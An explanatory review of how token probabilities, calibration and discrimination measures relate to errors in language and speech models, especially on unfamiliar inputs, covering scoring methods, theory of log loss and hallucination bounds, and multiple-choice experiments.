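# Token probability as a sign of error on out-of-distribution inputs in language and speech models

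## Background: token probabilities, correctness and unfamiliar inputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one, often the likeliest. Speech models work in much the same way, except that the input, the output or both are sound. Since the model already computes these probabilities, they are a natural thing to try as a warning sign, with low probability for the chosen tokens suggesting that the answer is more likely to be wrong. Such a warning would be most useful on inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* inputs, because models tend to make more mistakes on them. Whether it works depends a good deal on which probability is used and for what purpose. It is also hard to decide which inputs are unlike the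 training data when almost nobody outside the developer has seen that data.

### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. A function named the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formula for the k-th of K scores:

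p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

If three tokens have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the exponentials of those scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Scores of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The probabilities always add up to one, so however unusual the input is, the softmax divides all the probability among the tokens in the vocabulary. It leaves none for "none of these" unless a token expresses that.

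The resulting number is the token probability, and it depends on the input and on all the tokens before it. For a whole output, Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, multiply these probabilities together:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | y_1, x) × … × P(y_L | y_1 … y_(L−1), x)

Here x is the input, such as a sentence to translate or a recording to transcribe, and y is an output of L tokens. The product is the sequence likelihood, which is the probability of that exact string of tokens, not the probability that the string is true. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both correct replies, the total probability of answering Paris is split between them, so each has a likelihood lower than that total. Training can create a link between likelihood and correctness, as the theory of calibration explains, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

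### Turning an answer into one number

Sequence likelihood shrinks with every token. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, while two tokens at 0.5 give 0.25, so a short answer can score higher than a long one even when its individual tokens are less probable. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this dependence on length as a fundamental problem of sequence scores, and the usual remedy as ad hoc. That remedy is length normalisation, which Malinin and Gales popularised. It takes the L-th root of the product of the L token probabilities, which is their geometric mean. Twenty tokens at 0.9 then score 0.9. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, here 1.11.

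An average can hide a single low-probability token. Suppose an answer has nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.2, and the weak token is the year of a treaty. The geometric mean is 0.91, slightly higher than for the answer at 0.9 throughout. The minimum token probability is 0.2, which looks much more like a warning. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of confidence in computer-written code, uses the minimum on the intuition that one low-confidence token may mark an unreliable output. This intuition can be wrong when the token is only an unusual word. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that one such word can lower even a length-normalised score when the rest of the answer has high probability. The minimum is more exposed to this problem because it doesn't take the other tokens into account.

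In multiple-choice tests, the probability of a single token can serve as a measure of confidence. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, prompt their models to write the option letter first and use the highest probability at that position as first-token confidence. This measure makes good sense when the first token is the answer, but less sense when the response starts with a word such as "The".

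Three imaginary answers show how much the choice matters (the weak token in the middle column is not the first one, and the model always writes its likeliest token):

| Confidence score | Twenty tokens at 0.9 | Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.2 | Two tokens at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood (product) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Length-normalised likelihood (geometric mean) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
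| Minimum token probability | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First-token confidence | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The product puts the two-token answer on top and the geometric mean puts it last. By the minimum, the even answer wins.

All of these scores use only the probability of the most likely token or the chosen token. Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position. It is the sum of −p log p over the vocabulary, so it is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. For example, if the top token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) when one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 when fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. An answer can be scored by the average or the maximum entropy over its positions. Some methods, including the one in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), count only the K most likely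 tokens.

"Entropy" can also refer to measures that require several answers to the same question, and *LProp* (2026) briefly defines each kind. Token entropy is the positional average described above. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of several sampled answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. If seven samples out of ten mean Paris and three mean Lyon, and each sample counts equally, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean Paris but are worded differently, it is zero, even though the variety of wordings may have lowered the likelihood of each answer. To decide whether two answers share a meaning, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) uses a second model to check that each answer entails the other. Sampling ten answers takes ten generations, whereas a token probability needs only one.

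### Discrimination and calibration

A user might want a confidence score to have two different properties, discrimination and calibration. A score discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever the actual values. It is well calibrated if it matches how often answers at that score are right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be correct.

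The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random: the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Ties count one half, as Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, specify. For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is a common choice), takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in the bins:

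ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Now imagine two models that each answer ten questions and get five right. Model A gives 0.98 to every right answer and 0.92 to every wrong one. All 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer stand in the correct order, so the AUROC is 1.0. But all ten scores fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.5, and the ECE is 0.45. Model B gives 0.5 to everything. Half its answers are right, so its ECE is 0, and since every pair is a tie its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is perfectly calibrated and cannot help anyone find a single error. Model A is grossly overconfident, yet a user who knew to draw the line at 0.95 would catch every mistake. (Narrower bins that put 0.92 and 0.98 apart would raise Model A's ECE to 0.47, so the figure depends a little on the bins.)

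Given some labelled examples, Model A's confidences are easy to correct by mapping 0.98 to 1 and 0.92 to 0. Guo and colleagues compare several methods of this kind, all of which adjust the confidences after training. None of these methods can help Model B, whose confidence is constant, because any function of a constant is also constant. Guo and colleagues also assume that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the test data, which matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs.

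Real systems show milder forms of both. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions and measured the length-normalised likelihood of each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Right answers averaged 0.833 and wrong ones 0.658. The scores partly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.757, but most people would read a typical wrong answer's score as "probably right".

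Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) report results in *TRACE* that resemble Model B's. Their model answered only 86 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly. Giving every answer the same confidence of about 0.105 would earn a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.0942. After calibration, all nineteen existing methods in the comparison had Brier scores of 0.093 or 0.094, hardly better than that of a constant confidence, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.435 to 0.661.

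In the same comparison, Xu and colleagues applied every score to the same answers, so the results show how much the choice of score matters in practice. Averaged over four tasks, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.674, the minimum 0.717, the geometric mean 0.719, average token entropy 0.734 and sequence likelihood 0.758. Sequence likelihood did best even though it is not normalised for length. Perhaps length is itself informative, since long answers to short questions may go wrong more often, but these averages cannot confirm it. The order also changed with the task. On arithmetic problems, average entropy beat sequence likelihood, 0.816 to 0.791. Averages can also hide a bad token. Among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with sharper local spikes were wrong considerably more often.

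Even once a token-probability score has been chosen, its value depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The token score's average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Average ECE barely changed despite this large improvement, going from 0.309 to 0.308, because the scores went from far too low (a mean of 0.149) to too high (0.732), and both count equally towards ECE.

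### Acting on a score

In selective answering, a system answers when its confidence score clears a threshold and declines otherwise, perhaps passing the case to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucination detection similarly, as applying a threshold to an uncertainty score to get a yes or no.

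An operator who treats Model A's scores as probabilities of being correct and sets the threshold at 0.9 accepts all ten answers, five of them wrong. A threshold of 0.95 would accept only the five right ones. Discrimination limits how good the best threshold can be, while calibration determines whether the operator can choose it without labelled examples. Kim and Kang's mean scores for identical answers were 0.149 under one prompt and 0.732 under another, so a threshold chosen under one prompt may not suit another.

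Raising the threshold for accepting an output reduces the share of wrong outputs accepted but increases the share of right outputs rejected. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of these two rates at the threshold where they are equal. For example, if a threshold accepts 30 of 200 wrong outputs and rejects 150 of 1,000 right ones, both rates are 15%, so the EER is 15%. Model A has an EER of zero. Model B's score does not rank its outputs, so by the usual convention its EER is 50%. The EER does not depend on how common errors are, because one rate is a share of the wrong outputs only and the other is a share of the right outputs only. A recogniser that gets one word in a thousand wrong and one that gets every second word wrong can both have an EER of 15%, but the words accepted from the first are far less likely to be wrong.

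Kuan and colleagues therefore add a measure closer to how uncertainty scores are used in practice. They reject the most uncertain answers step by step, plot the accuracy of the remaining answers, and take the area under that curve. The area depends on both the uncertainty ranking and the model's accuracy before any rejection, so they also report the original accuracy.

### What counts as unfamiliar

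Strictly, an input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. One can arrange this by training a small model on a known corpus. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a language model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. Misspelt words are therefore almost certainly new to the model.

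Nobody outside the developers can check whether an input differs from the training data of the large commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Disclosure would not remove every difficulty. A benchmark that looks new may overlap with the pretraining data or closely resemble it (*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2024), so a model can look robust merely because it has seen the material before (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). It is also hard to define "the distribution" of a natural language (*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, 2026).

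Researchers test models on proxies for out-of-distribution inputs, using kinds of input that a model has probably seen little of. The most common proxy is a change of domain or language, such as medical jargon for a system trained on everyday text. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that performance can fall abruptly under severe shifts of this sort, and Kang and colleagues give the example of a mainly English model used on a language with little training data. Another proxy is questions about rare facts, where the wording is ordinary and only the knowledge is scarce. In speech, experimenters add noise to recordings, which makes the message harder to hear without changing it.

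A speech recogniser may receive audio with nothing to transcribe, such as silence, music or a humming fan. The correct transcript is then empty, and any words are a hallucination, meaning output that the input does not support. Similarly, a model may be asked a question that its input does not answer. AQUA-Bench, one of the test sets that Grace and Wang use, has recordings with too little evidence to answer the question, option lists that lack the correct answer, and option lists that do not fit the question. The model should abstain in all three cases, so a high token probability is desirable for "cannot tell" but undesirable for an invented answer.

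None of these proxies proves that an input is unfamiliar. A speech recogniser may have been trained on plenty of street noise, and a language model's training data may contain a hundred copies of a web page that states an obscure fact. If a study doesn't find lower confidence on "unfamiliar" inputs, the reason may be only that the inputs were familiar to the model.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is also a separate task from detecting a wrong output, since a model can transcribe an unfamiliar accent perfectly and get an ordinary sentence wrong. Malinin and Gales tested the two tasks separately, in translation and in speech recognition. They also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is inherent in the task, as when a sentence has several good translations. Knowledge uncertainty comes from the model's lack of understanding of the data, and should ideally rise on unfamiliar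 inputs. To separate the two, they compared the predictions of several models and treated disagreement as a sign of knowledge uncertainty. A single model's token probability mixes both kinds, so a low value may only mean that several synonyms would fit.

### Cascades, speech LLMs and speech-to-speech models

One design for a spoken assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model answers it, and a speech synthesiser may read the answer aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this chained design for applications that need lasting transcripts or checks on the text before the system speaks. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) names two drawbacks. The cascade adds delay, and the recogniser's errors carry over to the text model, which works from whatever words are in the transcript. A transcript also omits tone of voice. *On The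 Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions sarcasm, where the melody of a sentence can reverse the meaning of its words.

A speech LLM takes audio directly and answers in text, without needing an intermediate transcript. In the scheme Arora and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, an adapter shortens the series and fits it to the language model, and the language model predicts text tokens as usual. Because the model still uses a softmax over a text vocabulary, every confidence score defined above applies without change.

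A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, and many of these models also generate text along the way. *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes a typical design in which a language model predicts the text tokens of the reply, and a further decoder predicts speech tokens from that text and the language model's hidden states. *DuplexOmni* (2026) follows the similar Thinker-Talker structure of the Qwen-Omni models, in which the Thinker generates text and the Talker turns it into short audio codes, six for every 480 milliseconds of speech. This text is only the model's reply. Models that listen and speak at once typically produce no transcript of the user's words, so *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (Hu, Ferchichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a component to produce one. The token probabilities available therefore depend on the model's design.

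Most published tests of confidence in speech use speech LLMs that answer in text. Kuan et al. and Grace and Wang sampled or scored text answers from models such as Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni can also speak, but these tests do not use its speech output. Comparisons of whole systems often use only text output too. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) compares only the Thinker, the part of Qwen2.5-Omni that generates text, with a cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper and a text model. Such findings apply to a speech-to-speech model only to the extent that its text tokens reflect its confidence, and the tests do not cover the probabilities of its audio tokens.

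## What theory predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the log loss. This choice of loss is the main theoretical reason to expect token probabilities to carry information about errors. It supports fairly strong conclusions about text that resembles the training text, but very weak ones about anything else.

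### What log loss rewards

If a model gives probability q to the token that comes next in the training text, its loss on that token is −log q. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. Suppose that one context occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "blue" 70 times, "grey" 20 times and "black" 10 times. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, matching their frequencies, has an average loss of 0.80 there. The average loss rises to 0.97 if the model gives "blue" a higher probability (0.9, 0.05 and 0.05), and to 0.89 if it gives "blue" a lower one (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2).

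No other probabilities beat the matching ones. Write p_k for the share of occurrences in which token k comes next, and q_k for the model's probability. The average loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p_k log q_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The first part on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative because log t is never more than t − 1, and is zero only when every q_k equals p_k. So the loss is lowest at the true conditional frequencies. The survey by Kang and colleagues calls the two parts Bayes risk and excess risk, and identifies them with data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty.

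Real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss, because most long contexts occur once or never and the same weights have to handle all of them. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) therefore assume only that no simple adjustment of the finished model's probabilities would lower the loss much. They prove that a model meeting this condition is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated model nearly meets the condition. For example, suppose a model gives 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time. Its average log loss for predicting whether those answers are right is 0.696. Lowering all those confidences to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

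This argument supports calibration, but it only partly supports discrimination. If a calibrated score varies at all, it must rank right answers above wrong ones more often than not, since answers scored 0.8 are right more often than answers scored 0.6. But a calibrated score may vary little or not at all, as with Model B's constant 0.5.

### Where the guarantee stops

The training loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies of text, whether or not the text is true. If 70 of 100 web pages say a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, the loss favours giving that myth a probability of 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists such copied errors among the causes of false output, along with causes that would remain even if the training text had no errors.

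The theory has a more basic gap for unfamiliar inputs. The loss is an average over contexts in the training data, so the probabilities a model would give in a context that never occurs there do not affect it. A toy model shows the consequence. It predicts whether a plant "thrives" or "dies" from x, the amount of water the plant gets minus the average amount. The model gives "thrives" a score of 2x and "dies" a score of 0, which the softmax turns into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) for "thrives". This probability is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.88 at x = 1. If every plant in the training data had x between −1 and 1, and plants in this range thrived at the rates the model predicts, the model is perfectly calibrated on its training data.

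At x = 10 the same formula gives 0.999999998, even though the plant is under water. It would give the same probability if plants thrived under water, because no training example covers that region. Another model, whose score rose up to x = 1 and then fell, would have had the same training loss. The network's architecture and training determine how it extends its scores far from the data, and therefore whether its confidence there is high or low.

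### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the large family of classifiers built from ReLU units behaves like the plant model. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in a single region. There the gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the top class tends to 1. The result holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in that region, a condition that should rarely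 fail in practice.

Dividing all scores by a constant (temperature scaling, a standard way to repair calibration) doesn't help. Dividing by 10 lowers the plant model's probability at x = 10 to 0.88, but at x = 100 the probability is again almost 1. Changing the architecture can help. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes as that distance grows. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding one extra class to a classifier can rule out arbitrarily high confidence on far-away inputs.

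The theorem applies only loosely to language models, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and words cannot be scaled up. Hein and colleagues note the same restriction for images, whose pixel values are bounded, and digital audio also has a maximum loudness. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, also contain normalisation layers. In its standard form, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so making a vector ten times as long leaves the result practically the same. Transformers usually have such a layer just before the output, which bounds the token scores and so keeps every softmax probability under a fixed ceiling below 1.

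That ceiling can be too high to prevent a normalised network from being extremely overconfident. A vector with 4,096 entries has a length of 64 after normalisation. If the output weights for two tokens differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their scores can be as large as 32, which leaves the less likely token with a probability of about 10^−14.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related bound for infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the expected output after training stays bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets make it grow without limit. In their small experiments, the plain networks continued their trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones levelled off, though a prediction can level off at the wrong value.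 The bound also depends on how training proceeds, because even with normalisation, some of the weights that best fit the training data can produce arbitrarily large outputs.

Some experiments point the opposite way from Hein's theorem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly different data. They measured the difference by training a small classifier to tell the test data from the training data, where a score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable and 1 meant they were perfectly separable. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved towards the best single prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the average frequency of each label. Confidence therefore usually fell. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs fit the learned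 weights poorly and produce weaker internal signals, so the network's built-in constants determine the output. Inputs designed to fool the network were an exception.

The two results are compatible because they cover different inputs. Hein and colleagues studied inputs scaled up without limit, while Kang, Setlur and colleagues used noisy or rotated images, sketches in place of photographs, and similar changes, which are a better guide to the unfamiliar inputs that real systems receive. The second study provides little evidence about text generators, however, because its only text model classified product reviews. For a generator, the corresponding constant prediction would be the overall frequency of each token in the training text, which is a very spread-out distribution. A generator also conditions on its own earlier tokens, which may look ordinary even when the original input does not.

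### Paraphrases, length and later training

When several wordings of the right answer share its probability, a wrong answer can be the most likely string, even on familiar inputs. Suppose a model gives the right answer a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over four wordings, and a wrong answer 0.4, all in one wording. Each right wording has a probability of only 0.15, so a program that picks the most likely string returns the wrong answer, although the model gives the right meaning more probability overall. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the more extreme example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly produce gibberish.

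Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ask when training with log loss also calibrates a model over meanings. They sample several answers, use a second model to reduce each to a short standard form, and take the share of the most common form as the confidence. Their theory extends the argument about easy gains. To lower its confidence in the answer Paris from 0.7 to 0.6, a model has to lower the probability of every wording of that answer, starting at the first token. It can do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer Paris. Base models should therefore be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, but lose this calibration when they reason step by step first, because the outcome of the reasoning is hard to predict.

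Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one step in this argument, the equivalence between calibration over meanings and the absence of a certain kind of easy gain. For the other steps, they prove weaker statements, and their experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters matched the predictions. Their theory requires the test questions to form a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution, so it does not cover out-of-distribution questions.

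Length normalisation has no comparable support from theory. The derivation from log loss applies to the original probabilities, not to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so outputs with a geometric mean of 0.9 need not be right nine times in ten.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on example answers, human preferences or automatic grades. This post-training changes which probabilities are best. Suppose the evidence gives Paris a 0.6 probability of being the right answer to a question and Lyon 0.4. Expected log loss is lowest when the model gives exactly these probabilities. If instead a grader awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that answers Paris with probability q and Lyon otherwise scores 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) points on average, or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The model therefore scores best by always answering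 Paris, with a token probability of 1 but an accuracy of 60%. Many training recipes include a term that keeps the model close to its base version, so the probability may stay well below 1.

Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is never the best reply under the same grading, because it always earns zero. They propose announcing a confidence target t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

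Post-training of this kind should damage calibration more than discrimination. If it raises one probability from 0.6 to 0.97 and another from 0.9 to 0.999, the probabilities no longer match how often the model is right, but they keep their order. The ranking is lost only when nearly all the probabilities end up at the same value.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, give a simple example of token probabilities that do not match the frequencies of events. They asked two chat models, GPT-4.1 and one from DeepSeek, to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten trials, five of which specified a fair coin, with an average token probability of at least 0.998. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 chose 4 with a probability of 0.96. "Heads" is a valid reply, so near-certainty that it is acceptable would be justified. The experiment cannot show that post-training caused these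 probabilities, because it had no base models for comparison and written accounts of coin flips may themselves favour heads.

### The likelihood of the input

All of the scores so far concern the output given the input, p(y | x). Another approach is to model the inputs, p(x), and refuse any input to which the model assigns a low probability. This test would easily reject the plant at x = 10. A language model can compute p(x) for a written prompt by multiplying the probabilities of the prompt's tokens.

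Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that low likelihood can fail badly as a sign of unfamiliar images. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. New photographs from the same collection took an average of 3.464 bits per dimension to encode, while photographs of house numbers took 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, which took 1.833 bits per dimension, than to clothing, which took 2.958.

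The effect also appeared in PixelCNN, which generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not prefer the animals and vehicles. The effect arises partly because the preferred images vary less. Simple, uniform data can be easy to predict without being familiar, as a page that repeats one word would be for a language model. A low likelihood can also mislead, because a rare surname makes a prompt less likely without making the question harder. The failure of input likelihood on these images is therefore poor evidence about output likelihood, and vice versa.

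### Calibration and false statements

How often should a well-trained model be wrong? Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit for arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which no rule can predict. Their calibration concerns facts, however worded, and their limit depends on the monofact rate, the share of facts in the training data that appear there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this share is close to the probability that the next fact from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With n training documents, the simplest form of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

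rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half the facts appear only once in the training data, there are a million possible falsehoods per fact, n is a million, and miscalibration is zero, then at least 49% of the model's statements of this type are false. The proof assumes flawless training data, no prompts, at most one fact per document, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. It does not apply to arithmetic or other systematic knowledge, and it implies little about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data.

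Kalai and colleagues generalise the result by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. Mix valid strings from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors, and accept a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid strings / possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the model's total probability for accepted strings and their actual share of text. It also equals the slope of the log loss as one scales those probabilities up or down, so it should be near zero after ordinary pretraining. The yes-or-no classifier is a threshold on sequence likelihood, so a calibrated model must generate many errors where likelihood separates valid strings from random errors poorly. The converse doesn't follow, though it would be more useful for detecting errors.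 Users see the errors that the model generates, which tend to be ones to which it assigns high likelihood.

A further theorem in the same work covers models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It shows that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. Correction terms lower this bound considerably when the amount of data is moderate. With a million examples, 20% of them birthdays that appear only once, and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8%.

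None of these bounds implies that a model assigns high probability to its false statements. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365, or 0.003, so a threshold on token probability would catch the guess. If hallucinations arose only in this way, token probability would be an excellent way to detect them.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't match the distribution of text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that puts any probability on statements outside its training data will almost always put some on falsehoods. Das and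 Srivastava also observe that one of the original bounds becomes uninformative for a very large corpus, and derive replacements that don't depend on corpus size.

The bounds still rest on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is probably where the framework differs most from real models, which can often infer true statements they have never seen. The bounds also don't cover unfamiliar prompts. Kalai and Vempala expect such prompts to make hallucination worse, and give the example of a request to name the fifteen elves of San Salami, which has no true completion.

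In a newer theory, Guo and Li (2026, *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*) consider a model that must judge whether a string is one of the facts in its training data, but has too little memory to store them all exactly. Under log loss, the best use of that memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, most non-facts zero confidence, and a fixed fraction of non-facts exactly the same confidence as the facts. No confidence threshold can separate those non-facts from the facts. The fraction is 1 in 16 with 4 bits of memory per fact and about 1 in 1,000 with 10 bits, which is still billions of strings if there are trillions of possible falsehoods.

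Guo and Li trained small transformers on 15,145 random strings, and the models gave some non-facts confidence in the same high range as the facts, though less neatly than the theorem predicts. When fine-tuned on 10,000 identification numbers or real ISBNs, the language model Qwen3.5-2B came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum memory for its error rates. The models in these experiments learned their confidence from training on the true-or-false question itself, so the results apply to the token probabilities of a generated answer only by analogy.

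### Predictions to test

1. On familiar material, base models that answer briefly and directly should be calibrated. After post-training, or with step-by-step reasoning, confidence should run ahead of accuracy while the AUROC stays well above 0.5.

2. On unfamiliar inputs calibration should get worse, because nothing in training ties confidence to accuracy there. Theory leaves open whether confidence stays high, as in the plant model, or sinks towards a constant prediction. A fair test needs the AUROC within the unfamiliar inputs alone. On a mixture, it can look good merely because the model is less confident on the unfamiliar group, where most of the errors are.

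3. Grouping sampled answers by meaning should beat sequence likelihood on free-form questions, and add little when the answer is a single option letter.

4. Wrong answers about rare facts should have low probability if the model spreads its guesses evenly. If limited memory is the cause, some of them should be as confident as the right answers, and no threshold will remove them.

5. A speech recogniser whose training data contain no silent recordings could have any level of confidence on silence. In a cascade, the text model receives only the transcript, so its probabilities cannot reveal a misheard word that happens to make a sensible sentence.

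## Tests on written questions, familiar and unfamiliar

Most experiments on token probability use public question sets, many of them years old. The models' training data probably included a lot of similar material, so these sets are a reasonable stand-in for familiar inputs. Right answers to these questions tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, and most of the probabilities are too high. Fewer experiments test shifted inputs, and some of those measure something other than the probability of the answer.

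### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are well suited to this kind of test because each has one right answer, which the model can give as a single letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on such questions in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. The probability of the chosen letter was consistently miscalibrated, but in models that did well on the questions, it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

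The 2024 version of the study tested 14 models. Each model answered up to 6,000 questions from each of five benchmarks, with two prompt wordings. A program searched each reply for the option letter and recorded that token's probability. The average AUROC rose from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got 29.1% of the questions right, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 86.6% right. Across the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC and −0.21 with calibration error. The second correlation is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

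Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. But some models don't fit the trend in ranking. SOLAR 10.7B and Mixtral 8x7B both answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly but had AUROCs of only about 0.60, while Llama 3 8B reached 0.712 with an accuracy of 58.6%. Something other than ability must also matter, perhaps the details of each model's training. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the conclusion is a prediction about current models.

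They also tried using the chosen letter's raw score instead of its probability on the 12 models for which they could get raw scores. The probability had the higher AUROC for ten of them.

Like the overconfident Model A, the chat models gave confidence scores that were poorly calibrated but still useful. In a variant of the test, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one or two points, and declining to answer earned nothing. Plaut and colleagues chose a confidence threshold from just 20 labelled questions, and declining to answer below it raised the models' point totals substantially.

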